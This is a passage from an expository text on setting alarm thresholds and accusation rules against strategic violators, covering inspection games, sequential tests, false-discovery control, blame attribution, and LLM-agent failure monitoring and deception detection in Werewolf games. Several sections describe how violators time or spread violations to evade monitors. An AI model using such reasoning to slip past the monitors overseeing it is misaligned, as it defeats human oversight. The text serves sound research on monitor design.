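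| Cutoff | Chance of a wrongful penalty | Expected penalty | Firms that offer the discount | Firms wrongly penalised | Value of discounts not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $79,000 | 207 | 33 | $31.5 million |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | $33,000 | 666 | 44 | $5.6 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | $11,000 | 886 | 20 | $0.6 million |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.5 cuts each firm's risk by more than half, but more than three times as many firms offer the discount, so the number of wrongful penalties rises from 33 to 44. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 cuts the risk by about two thirds, but participation grows by only a third, so wrongful penalties fall to 20.

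Kaplow gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold increases the number of false convictions. For a firm that is just indifferent about going ahead, the value of its activity multiplied by the density of firms at that value must exceed the share of firms whose activity is worth more. In this example, the condition holds whenever the expected penalty is above $50,000. The same condition determines when a tax rate is so high that lowering it would raise more revenue.

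The number of wrongful penalties is a poor measure of harm here. The authority penalises fewer innocent firms at a cutoff of 1 than at 1.5, but only because the lower cutoff deters most of them from a useful activity. A designer who raised the cutoff and then saw more false accusations might wrongly conclude that the monitor had become less accurate.

The same shift can make a flag less reliable. Suppose another 60 firms gain so much from predatory pricing that none of these cutoffs deters them. At a cutoff of 1, a firm whose evidence is exactly at the cutoff has a 22% probability of guilt. At a cutoff of 1.5, the probability for a firm exactly at the cutoff is 20%, even though the evidence against it is stronger, because lawful discounts have become much more common. Precision falls from 61% to 48%.

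False convictions can increase in another way when enforcement begins with a known crime, such as a murder or a car theft. In Kaplow's version of this case, innocent people come under suspicion only because someone else has committed a crime. Suppose 1,000 crimes occur each year and each has a 2% chance of leading to the conviction of an innocent person, resulting in 20 wrongful convictions. If a stricter standard halves that chance but weakens deterrence so much that crimes rise to 3,000, wrongful convictions rise to 30. Unlike the firms offering discounts, the people wrongly convicted in this case gain nothing from the change that puts them at risk.

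## Choosing an alarm rate against a strategic violator

The deterrence condition describes how agents react to a monitor that keeps the same cutoff whatever they do. Most monitors react too, flagging more readily when violations are common and more cautiously when they are rare. An inspection game models both reactions, with an inspector who decides how to look for violations and an inspectee who decides whether to commit one. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain that ordinary statistics isn't enough here because a standard test treats the truth as a fact of nature, while in an inspection an opponent chooses whether to commit a violation.

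### The paradox of the simplest game

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment with a simple version of the game. A citizen can steal 5 points. An inspector can pay 5 points to check the citizen, and earns 10 for catching a thief. A thief who is caught keeps the 5 points but loses 6 as punishment.

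| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen steals | Citizen −1, inspector +5 | Citizen +5, inspector 0 |
| Citizen is honest | Citizen 0, inspector −5 | Citizen 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the citizen should be honest, which makes checking a waste of money. If the inspector then stops checking, the citizen should steal, and the inspector should start again. The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, is mixed, meaning both sides choose at random with certain probabilities.

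Each side must act with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. The inspector is indifferent when the theft rate times 10 equals the 5 points lost by checking, so citizens steal half the time. Citizens are indifferent when the chance of a check times the 6-point punishment equals the 5 points stolen, so the inspector checks 83% of the time. Raising the punishment to 25 points lowers the checking rate to 20%, but citizens still steal half the time.

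The violation rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, and the punishment affects only how often the inspector checks. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) calls this the central paradox of law enforcement. George Tsebelis, who brought the game into the study of crime, used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a strategic opponent as a fixed risk.

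The punishment does matter if the inspector keeps the fine. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models ticket checks on Munich's public transport this way. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1.20 and the fine is €60, 2% of passengers dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves that share, because each fare dodger caught then brings in twice as much.

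### Missing nuclear material

In these games, a check always reveals the truth. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) instead treats inspection as a statistical test whose data an inspectee can manipulate to hide a violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) summarises the solution, which first finds the best test for each possible false-alarm probability and then finds the equilibrium false-alarm probability and violation rate.

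An earlier report, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, works through the method for nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material has not gone to forbidden uses. For each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + net inflow − closing stock

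The result is zero if nothing is missing and every measurement is exact. Because measurements have errors, even an honest operator's plant can show a shortfall, and the inspectors must decide how large a shortfall justifies an alarm. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 kg, and an operator who wants to divert material needs 8 kg. The expected shortfalls with and without diversion are then two standard deviations apart, the same separation as between violators and innocent agents in the running example. An alarm threshold of 6.6 kg gives a false-alarm probability of 5% and detects the diversion 64% of the time.

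The operator can try to hide the diversion by spreading it over several periods. Avenhaus and Zamir show that, for a given false-alarm probability, the inspectors' best test is to add up the shortfalls from all the periods and compare the total with a threshold. Errors in the stocktakes between periods cancel out in the total. If inspectors overestimate the stock at the end of January, January's shortfall looks too small and February's too large by the same amount.

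The total rises by 8 kg however the operator spreads the diversion, so every schedule is equally likely to be caught by this test. But some schedules would be easier to detect with a different test. The operator's best schedule takes more material in the periods whose errors contribute most to the uncertainty of the total. With two equally precise periods, it takes half in each. Against the operator's best schedule, the total contains all the useful evidence, so no other test does better.

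This result assumes that the timing of detection does not matter and that the operator cannot back out. If early diversion does extra damage, the inspectors may need to raise the alarm after the first period, and the operator may abandon the plan if the first shortfall looks suspicious. Avenhaus and Zamir could solve that version only numerically.

A violator can also learn from false alarms. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, the inspector makes one hidden inspection during a period, and the operator wants a violation to last as long as possible before anyone finds it. After a false alarm, the operator knows that the inspection is over and violates immediately. With perfect inspections, the violation lasts an average of 37% of the period. If half of all inspections before a violation cause a false alarm, this rises to 42%, even though the inspection still detects every violation already under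 way.

### What determines the violation rate

Once the best test is known, two conditions determine the equilibrium. The cutoff has to leave the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating, so it depends on the inspectee's payoffs and the quality of the evidence. The violation rate has to make that cutoff the inspector's best choice. From the flagging rule, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, L, must equal r times the number of innocents per violator. Rearranging gives

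violation rate = r ÷ (r + L)

This is Avenhaus and Zamir's condition, rewritten in terms of the penalty ratio. The laboratory game is the special case where the inspector has no evidence before acting, so L is 1. The inspector loses 5 points for a wasted check and gains 5 for a successful one, so r is also 1 and the violation rate is 50%.

We can apply these conditions to the monitor of 10,000 agents. Suppose the sanction is twice the gain from a violation (f = 2g), violators keep their gain, and the monitor and the agents choose simultaneously. Agents are then indifferent when J is 0.5, which happens at a cutoff of about 1.93. At that cutoff, the false-positive rate is 2.7%, recall is 53% and L is about 6.5. The table's figures are derived from the model, not observed in a real monitor.

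| Penalty ratio r | Violation rate | Violators caught | Violators missed | Innocents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 80 | 72 | 262 | 23% |
| 1 | 13% | 705 | 634 | 230 | 75% |
| 10 | 61% | 3,198 | 2,875 | 104 | 97% |

A heavier penalty on false accusations leaves the cutoff unchanged and raises the number of violations. At first, it makes the monitor more cautious, which makes violating more attractive. As violations become more common, each suspicion is more likely to be correct, until the monitor returns to its old cutoff despite the heavier penalty. An innocent agent's risk of being flagged is 2.7% in every row, so the number of innocent agents flagged falls only because fewer agents are innocent.

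Precision rises from 23% to 97% only because violators are more common. A designer who judged the penalty by its effect on precision would call it a great success, even though violations rise fortyfold.

The paradox about punishment is weaker when the monitor has evidence. If the sanction doubles to 4g, agents are indifferent when J is 0.25, and the cutoff rises to about 2.66. Evidence at that cutoff is much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of about 28, so for r = 1 the violation rate falls from 13% to 3.5% and an innocent agent's risk falls from 2.7% to 0.4%. A larger punishment can't have this effect in the simplest game because the inspector has no evidence with which to be more selective.

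### Equilibria with more violations

The running example has two other equilibria. In one, the monitor flags everyone and everyone violates. Agents gain nothing by complying because they are sanctioned anyway, and the monitor has no reason to spare anyone because no one is innocent. Avenhaus and Zamir found the same outcome in one version of their game and called it an open conflict.

J is also 0.5 at a low cutoff of about 0.07, where the monitor flags 97% of violators and 47% of innocents. The violation rate there is 39% for r = 0.1, 87% for r = 1 and 98% for r = 10. This equilibrium is unstable. If the monitor lowers its cutoff slightly, J falls below 0.5 and more agents violate, which gives the monitor reason to lower the cutoff again, until every agent violates and is flagged.

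The main version of Avenhaus and Zamir's model has only one equilibrium because the operator loses less from a false alarm than from a justified one, so an operator who expects an alarm whatever it does still prefers to comply. In the running example, by contrast, a flagged violator loses f but keeps g, and so ends up better off than a flagged innocent.

A designer can remove the two bad equilibria by ensuring that innocent agents lose less from a flag than violators do, for example through a quick review that clears them. If an innocent agent loses 0.5g from a flag and a violator still loses 2g, only the equilibrium with the high cutoff remains. The false-positive rate there is 2.4%, and with r = 1 the violation rate is 12%, so little else changes.

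### Announcing the alarm rate in advance

An inspector can do much better by committing to a test before the inspectee acts, which Avenhaus calls inspector leadership. The inspector credibly announces a false-alarm probability, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply. The inspector's best choice is the probability that makes the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating, and in equilibrium the inspectee complies.

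Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach the same result for tests with several stages. They note that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party about the procedure in advance.

In the running example, suppose the monitor commits to a cutoff of 1.9, slightly below the point of indifference. J is then 0.51, and every agent does slightly better by complying. The monitor flags about 287 agents, all of them innocent. Without commitment, and with r = 1, it flagged 230 innocent agents, caught 705 violators and missed 634. Commitment therefore eliminates all 1,339 violations but adds 57 false accusations.

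Commitment is difficult because the monitor has a reason to break its promise. Once everyone complies, every flag is false, so the monitor would do better to flag no one, but then agents would start violating again. A monitor that regularly updates its base rate and recalculates its cutoff breaks the promise automatically. This favours a false-alarm budget, which keeps the cutoff fixed when violations disappear. The budget must still be large enough to deter violations. In the example, a budget of 0.1% would do so only if the sanction were above 7.3g.

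Agents also have to know about the commitment and believe it. Institutions usually publish their sanctions, but agents often must guess how closely they are monitored. The calculation assumes that announcing the cutoff does not help violators lower their scores. A designer who worries about this could publish the monitor's error rates but keep the details of its evidence secret.

The inspector must also prefer compliance to catching a violation. Avenhaus assumes this by treating a detected violation as a failure for the inspector, though a smaller one than an undetected violation. A monitor rewarded for each correct flag might instead prefer an equilibrium with many violators. Avenhaus notes that if Munich had only one ticket inspector, that inspector would collect many fines because so many passengers would stop paying, which the transport association would not want.

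Deterrence can also do more harm than it prevents. If the monitor flagged no one, all 10,000 agents would violate. Preventing this results in 287 false accusations, which is worthwhile only if a false accusation does less than about 35 times the harm of an undetected violation.

When an inspector has only a few inspections to use over many periods, commitment deters violations until the inspections run out. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspectee who can count the inspector's visits. With one inspection, two periods and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second. This schedule is the same with or without commitment, but the inspectee sometimes violates in the first period if the inspector has not committed to it. If the inspector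 has committed, the inspectee complies while the inspection remains and violates in the second period if it has already been used.

### Why low precision can be a sign of success

If ten agents violate despite the announced cutoff, perhaps because their gains are unusually large, the monitor catches about five of them and flags 287 innocents, so its precision is about 2%. A monitor that flagged the same number of agents at random would have a precision of 0.1%. Both figures are low, but only the first monitor deters violations. Without it, almost all of the other 9,990 agents would violate.

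In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the transport association's ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. Low revenue could therefore mean either that the checks were deterring fare dodgers or that fare dodgers were escaping them. Avenhaus suggests that people who regularly travelled without tickets often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them.

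To tell success from failure, a designer needs evidence that doesn't come from the flags:

- Staged violations show whether the monitor can detect anything. Of 100 realistic ones, the monitor with a cutoff of 1.9 would flag about 54 and the random monitor about 3.
- Thorough audits of randomly chosen agents show how common violations really are, including those the monitor misses. A low rate rules out the possibility that precision is low because most violators are escaping.
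- Reducing monitoring at randomly chosen sites, and announcing the change, shows whether the monitor deters. If violations rise there compared with other sites, fear of the monitor was keeping them down.

The last and most direct kind of evidence comes from reducing monitoring at some sites and checking whether violations increase. A monitor that detects staged violations very well may still deter nobody, because the people it watches might never have violated anyway. An independent audit has to count the violations, because a site with less monitoring will produce fewer flags whether or not behaviour has changed. If reducing monitoring could cause too much harm, the designer can increase it at some sites instead, although this shows only the effect of additional monitoring.

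### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the predictions of the simplest game on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz and then became citizens, who could steal from one another, or inspectors. They played 15 rounds with a punishment of 6 and another 15 with a punishment of 25, and about half faced the heavier punishment first. In theory, the heavier punishment should have cut checks from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%.

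The heavier punishment reduced checks, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict. When the punishment was high, inspectors checked more than 20% of the time, so theft lost money on average, which gave citizens good reason to steal less. When the punishment was low, inspectors checked too little, and citizens stole more than half the time. Punishment therefore deterred theft partly because inspectors didn't adjust enough.

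Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulations of people who learn imperfectly or make random errors in their decisions, and concluded that the participants did both. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, also found that people learned only slowly in this game. That paper reports the same number of participants and the same pattern, so it probably describes the same experiment and should not count as independent confirmation.

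A later experiment changed the inspectors' incentives, which makes it more relevant to a penalty on false accusations. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested 200 people and found that stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as the theory predicts. But inspectors also checked more often, although in theory their incentives should affect only the citizens' behaviour.

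A penalty on false accusations weakens the incentive to act on suspicion, so Rauhut's result suggests that the penalty would increase violations. The result also suggests that the monitor would flag less often, at least for a while, which would give innocent agents some of the protection they lack in equilibrium. The experiments test this only indirectly, because the checks made no errors and did not harm honest citizens.

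### Small populations and imitation

Ishikawa and Fontanari propose another reason why punishment might reduce crime. In their model, citizens and inspectors copy others who have done better instead of calculating an equilibrium, and they are more likely to switch when the difference in payoffs is larger. In a very large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. The average crime rate over a cycle still equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch, so the paradox remains.

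In a small population, chance eventually ends the cycles by eliminating one of the strategies. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half the citizens initially committing crimes and half the inspectors initially inspecting. Crime almost always died out when the punishment was very large. It also died out when the punishment was only slightly larger than the gain from crime, because all the inspectors ended up inspecting. Crime was most likely to take over when the punishment was moderate.

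This resolves the paradox only under restrictive assumptions. People can copy only strategies that someone is still using, so once the last criminal reforms, crime can never return, even if no one is inspecting. In a real population, someone would eventually notice the lack of inspections. The success of very large punishments also depends on the copying rule, which makes citizens respond strongly to them while inspectors, whose payoffs are much smaller, hardly change their behaviour.

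When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the punishment again doesn't matter, and the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is common enough to make inspecting worthwhile, all the inspectors start inspecting and crime dies out. If it is rarer than that, they stop inspecting and everyone eventually becomes a criminal.

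## Many suspects and repeated checks

Most monitors check the same agents again and again. If each check wrongly flags an innocent agent 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 1,000 checks is

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

After 100 checks the chance is about 10%, and after 5,000 it is above 99%. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that checks 1,000 innocent agents once each has a 63% chance of flagging at least one.

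Correlated errors leave the average at one false flag per 1,000 checks but change who receives the flags. Suppose 90% of innocent agents never trigger a false flag, while the other 10%, perhaps because they work unusual hours, trigger one in 1% of their checks. The average rate is still 0.1%. Over 1,000 checks each, almost all of that 10% receive at least one false flag, and they get ten each on average. The share of innocent agents who ever receive one falls from 63% to about 10%.

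### Stricter thresholds, repeated flags and accumulated evidence

Suppose the designer wants an innocent agent's risk of being falsely accused over all 1,000 checks to be no more than 1%. The table compares the original rule with three ways to achieve this. The figures are based on independent checks and the same score distributions as in the monitor of 10,000 agents. The last column is for an agent who violates at every check.

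| Rule | Innocent agent's risk over 1,000 checks | Average number of checks before a constant violator is accused |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse on one flag, 0.1% false-positive rate | 63% | 7 |
| Accuse on one flag, 0.001% false-positive rate | 1% | 85 |
| Accuse on five flags, 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.4% | 36 |
| Sequential test | at most 1% | 3 |

The stricter threshold in the second row comes from dividing the 1% budget by the number of checks. It keeps the total within the budget however the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. But recall at each check falls from 14% to 1.2%.

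Requiring several flags keeps the original threshold and relies on false flags being spread across agents. With independent errors, 26% of innocent agents receive two or more flags in 1,000 checks, but only 0.4% receive five or more. This protection fails when errors are correlated. Among the agents with unusual hours, 97% would still reach five flags.

The flags can also come from different observers. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) describes such a scheme for vehicles that share traffic information. When reports conflict, a central broker compares them and lowers its trust in agents that disagree with the majority. This assumes that most agents near the incident are honest, so the broker can also keep a few hidden observers to settle cases where one agent contradicts another. While it decides, the broker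 suspends every agent connected to the incident, including the innocent ones.

A sequential test uses the strength of each piece of evidence instead of counting flags. Each agent has a score that starts at 1, and after every check the monitor multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. If the agent is innocent, the expected score stays at 1. The score then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100, a result called Ville's inequality. A monitor that accuses only when the score reaches 100 will therefore falsely accuse at most 1% of innocent agents, however many checks it runs.

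The guarantee also holds if the monitor looks at the score after every check and decides when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property for audits in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing earlier results. An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property, because repeating it as the record grows makes a false alarm more likely.

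None of the remedies is good at catching a single violation. The stricter threshold catches one about 1% of the time, and the five-flag rule almost never does. The sequential test catches it about 10% of the time if it happens at the first check, but rarely if it happens later, because an innocent record lowers the score. After ten innocent checks, a typical score in the example is about two in a billion. If the agent then began violating, it would take about ten violations just to bring the score back to 1.

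Hospitals face this problem when a surgeon's results get worse after years of good work. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance, describes a chart that adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and never lets the total fall below zero, so that past good results cannot hide a decline. The chart also adjusts for each patient's risk. If it is set to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67 to the total, while that of a patient with a 50% risk adds only 0.29. With the floor at zero, however, the lifetime guarantee no longer holds, and even a surgeon whose performance never changes will trigger an alarm if the chart runs for long enough.

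*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a sequential test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, looking for hospitals where the odds of death were at least twice those expected. The test raised six alerts at three hospitals over 83 hospital-years. The state's public reports, which the study treated as correct, identified five cases at two hospitals, so the test flagged at least one hospital that the reports did not.

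### Controlling false alarms when scores are correlated

The score in a sequential test requires correct likelihood ratios, which are hard to obtain when successive pieces of evidence depend on each other. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, studied this problem in language-model agents that work through a task in steps. After each step, a second program called a verifier estimates the chance that the agent will reach the right answer. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

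Their method learns from past runs how much more probable a whole sequence of verifier scores is in failed runs than in successful ones. To set the alarm threshold, it takes another set of successful runs, records the highest value the ratio reached in each, and chooses a threshold that only the permitted share of successful runs should exceed. Those highest values already reflect the number of checks and the correlation between them, so the designer doesn't have to model either. Because the learned ratios may be wrong, the method does not rely on Ville's inequality to set the threshold.

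On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the verifier's estimate falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Same estimates, with the threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| Learned ratio, with the threshold set from past runs | 31% | 78% |

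Setting the threshold from past runs solved the false-alarm problem, and using the learned ratio recovered most of the lost recall. However, a limit of 40% would be far too loose for accusations. The guarantee also assumes that future successful runs resemble past ones. Testing is needed to determine how to choose thresholds for an AI system's single actions and whole episodes.

### Any false accusation, or a share of them

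When a monitor has many suspects, its designer can limit either the chance of making at least one false accusation or the expected share of accusations that are false. Statisticians call these the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate.

The Bonferroni method controls the familywise error rate by dividing the permitted risk by the number of suspects. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the false discovery rate as a target and gave a method for controlling it. Both methods start from p-values. An agent's p-value is the chance that an innocent agent would produce evidence at least as suspicious as the evidence against that agent. If a monitor has ten suspects and the limit is 5%, the Bonferroni method accuses only agents with p-values of 0.5% or less.

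| Suspect | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| C | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| D | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| E | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| F | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| G | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
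| H | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| I | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| J | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, or 0.005, and flags A and B. Benjamini and Hochberg's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each suspect a limit of 0.005 times their rank. E is the last suspect on the list whose p-value is within its limit, so the method flags E and everyone above E. That includes C, although C's p-value of 0.016 is above C's own limit. A monitor that compared each p-value with 0.05, without any correction, would also flag F.

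The Bonferroni guarantee holds for any correlation between suspects. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the errors are independent or tend to rise and fall together, but not for every kind of correlation. It also applies only to the average over many lists, so a particular list of five flags may contain three false ones. When everyone is innocent, the two targets are the same, because any flag makes the false share 100%.

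The false discovery rate is close to one minus precision, so limiting it resembles the minimum-precision rule, except that the designer doesn't need to know the base rate. The method has the same weakness. If A, B, D and E had all had p-values above 0.1, it would not have flagged C, even though the evidence against C would have been the same. This dependence on other agents' results may be acceptable for a list of agents to investigate, but it is hard to defend when the flag leads to punishment.

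The choice matters most when violators are fairly common. In the monitor of 10,000 agents with a base rate of 10%, a 5% Bonferroni limit catches about 8 of the 1,000 violators and makes almost no false accusations. Benjamini and Hochberg's method catches about 100 and falsely accuses about 5 agents. At a base rate of 1%, both methods flag fewer than two agents on average.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) combines both kinds of control with sequential tests. Its monitor keeps a score for each possible deviation by players in a repeated game. In a small game with four possible deviations and a limit of 20%, the Bonferroni version raises an alarm when any score reaches 20, and the Benjamini-Hochberg version also raises one when two scores reach 10. In 300 simulated runs with two weak deviations, the Benjamini-Hochberg version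 was never slower.

Small deviations take much longer to find. In a simulated football game, detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, so halving the deviation made detection take about four times as long. The tests also need a precise standard of correct behaviour, either the strategy each player is supposed to follow or what each player would have earned from other actions.

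### When someone has to be blamed

Sometimes an observer knows that something went wrong and has to decide who caused it. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) is about a group of players who each have a prescribed strategy, which may involve random choices. If they all follow their strategies, they reach a target with a probability of more than 1 − ε, where ε is small. When they miss the target, a blame function selects one player to blame from the record of everyone's actions.

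Alon and colleagues proved that if there are n players and only one of them deviates, some blame function satisfies

chance that the target is missed and an innocent player is blamed ≤ 2√((n − 1)ε)

This holds whichever player deviates and whatever that player does. If the honest failure rate is one in 10,000, the bound is 2% with two players and 6% with ten. If the rate is 1%, the bounds are 20% and 60%, so the result is useful only when honest players almost never fail.

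The proof begins with an observer who knows how each player would deviate. The observer compares the probability of each player's actions under the deviation and under the prescribed strategy, then blames the player with the highest likelihood ratio. An innocent player is blamed only if their honest actions look at least as suspicious as the deviator's. Alon and colleagues show that this is rare, with probability at most √((n − 1)ε). They then treat the problem as a game between the observer and an adversary who chooses the deviation, and use a standard theorem to show that the observer can do as well without knowing the deviation. The factor of 2 appears because the observer must always name the same player for a given record instead of choosing at random.

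The proof shows that a good blame function exists but doesn't give a way to build one. Alon and colleagues constructed one for a game in which players A and B take turns writing 0 or 1. In period n, the player whose turn it is should write 1 with probability μ/n, where μ is small. The players fail if A ever writes 1 and B writes 1 immediately afterwards. If μ is 1%, honest players fail in about 0.007% of games.

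Each time A writes 1, the blame function adds the chance that an honest B would write 1 next. If the total exceeds μ, it blames A, and otherwise it blames B. If A writes 1 in periods 1, 3 and 5, the total is only 0.92μ, but another 1 in period 7 brings it to 1.04μ. An honest A's total averages less than μ², so the chance of it exceeding μ is below μ. If A's total is no more than μ, an honest B had at most a chance of μ of writing 1 right after A did. An innocent player therefore has at most a 1% chance of being blamed for a failure.

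That low figure is possible mainly because failures are rare. In a simpler game from the same paper, two players each write a single digit, which should be 1 with probability μ, and they fail if both write 1. A player who cheats by always writing 1 raises the failure rate from μ² to μ, but the record of a failure is two ones whichever player cheated. If μ is 1%, the observer blames an innocent player in at most 1% of all games, but after a failure the observer can only guess whom to blame. Alon and colleagues use the same idea to show that no blame function could improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

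If honest players are certain to reach the target, the observer can identify a lone deviator with certainty, but may need an infinitely long record. In one example, two players toss coins to move a marker left or right, and honest tosses always bring it to a particular point eventually. If the observer sees only the first n moves, the bound on wrong blame shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many moves.

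These results assume that the observer knows the prescribed strategy exactly and that at most one player deviates. Alon and colleagues could not extend their proof to several deviators and left the question open. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) restates the single-deviator assumption when studying strategies that punish deviation. Such punishment deters only if it usually reaches the right player, since blaming the wrong one can let the deviator escape.

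### The option to accuse no one

A blame function has to name someone even when no one deviated. Suppose one of the two players cheats in 1 of every 1,000 single-digit games, with μ at 1%. In a million games, about 10 failures will result from cheating and about 100 from bad luck between honest players. A blame function names a player in all 110 cases and is right in about 5. At that precision, an observer who could stay silent should accuse only if a false accusation does less than about a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good.

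The same rule applies when the observer is sure that exactly one of several suspects is guilty. If three suspects have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, an observer forced to name someone picks the first and is wrong half the time. At a penalty ratio r of 3, naming requires a probability of 75%, so the observer should name no one and look for more evidence. With ten suspects, the most likely one may have a probability of only about 10%. Accusing that person makes sense only if r is below about one ninth.

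Studies of failures in groups of language-model agents usually require a method to name one agent as responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such systems and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases and blamed the wrong agent in the rest. The best accuracy for finding the step was 14.2%. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026) also score methods by how often they match a single labelled agent. That is reasonable for debugging, where a wrong name may waste only a few minutes of an engineer's time. It is less suitable if the system automatically shuts down the named agent, because a method that names no one when unsure scores no better than one that names the wrong agent.

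Some newer designs allow other answers. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs a model to list every agent against whom there is reasonably strong evidence, and to abstain by returning an empty list if it cannot confidently identify one. *POIROT* (2026) asks for a yes or no about each agent, but counts an answer as correct only if every entry is right. A method that misses one culprit therefore gets the same zero as one that accuses every innocent agent, and the scoring still contains no penalty ratio.

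An observer can also divide the blame among several agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines a property called Blackstone consistency, under which an uncertain observer never gives an agent more blame than the agent would receive if all the facts were known. Suppose two agents would receive 70 and 30 points of blame if all the facts were known. An uncertain observer who hands out all 100 points will give one of them too much unless the split is exactly right. To be sure of avoiding this, the observer has to leave some of the blame unassigned.

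### Language models playing Werewolf

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 games in which language models played Werewolf, a party game about accusation with several hidden culprits. Each game had two werewolves and six innocent players. Each night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer can learn another player's role, and the Doctor can protect someone. The Seer and the Doctor are both innocent. During the day, everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. Exile needs a majority, so the group can decline to exile anyone, but the werewolves can kill again the next night. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner.

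After each public statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The paper's figures for overall accuracy, precision and recall don't agree with its underlying counts, which are 702 correct flags, 213 false flags, 526 misses and 270 correct passes.

| Measure | Printed | Recomputed from the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 57% |
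| Precision | 72% | 77% |
| Recall | 48% | 57% |

The recomputed figures are more plausible because the counts for the four roles add up to the overall counts, yet the printed overall recall of 48% is lower than the recall for every role (51% to 61%). The paper also gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another, so its results are rough estimates at best.

The models' precision of 77% was only five percentage points higher than they would have achieved by flagging every statement, because speakers had labelled 72% of the judged statements as deceptive. Flagging every statement would also have given a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 72%, well above the models' accuracy of 57%. The models flagged 213 of the 483 truthful statements, a false-positive rate of 44%.

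In these figures, a statement can count as deceptive whether or not the speaker is a werewolf. Ordinary villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out, compared with 76% for werewolves. The Doctor and the Seer, who are innocent but have something to hide, attracted the most suspicion. On a scale from 0 to 100%, they averaged 61% and 55%, compared with 53% for the werewolves. Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57% before the Seer revealed what they had learned and 49% afterwards.

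## Rewarding and penalising the accuser

A threshold rule works only if the monitor applies it. Many accusations come from employees, victims, banks and paid inspectors, who have their own interests. They decide whether to look for violations and whether to report what they find, and a penalty for false accusations can change both decisions.

### Lies, mistakes and true reports that nobody can prove

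When an investigation does not uphold a report, the accuser may have lied, made an honest mistake or told the truth about something nobody could prove. A penalty affects each of these accusers differently.

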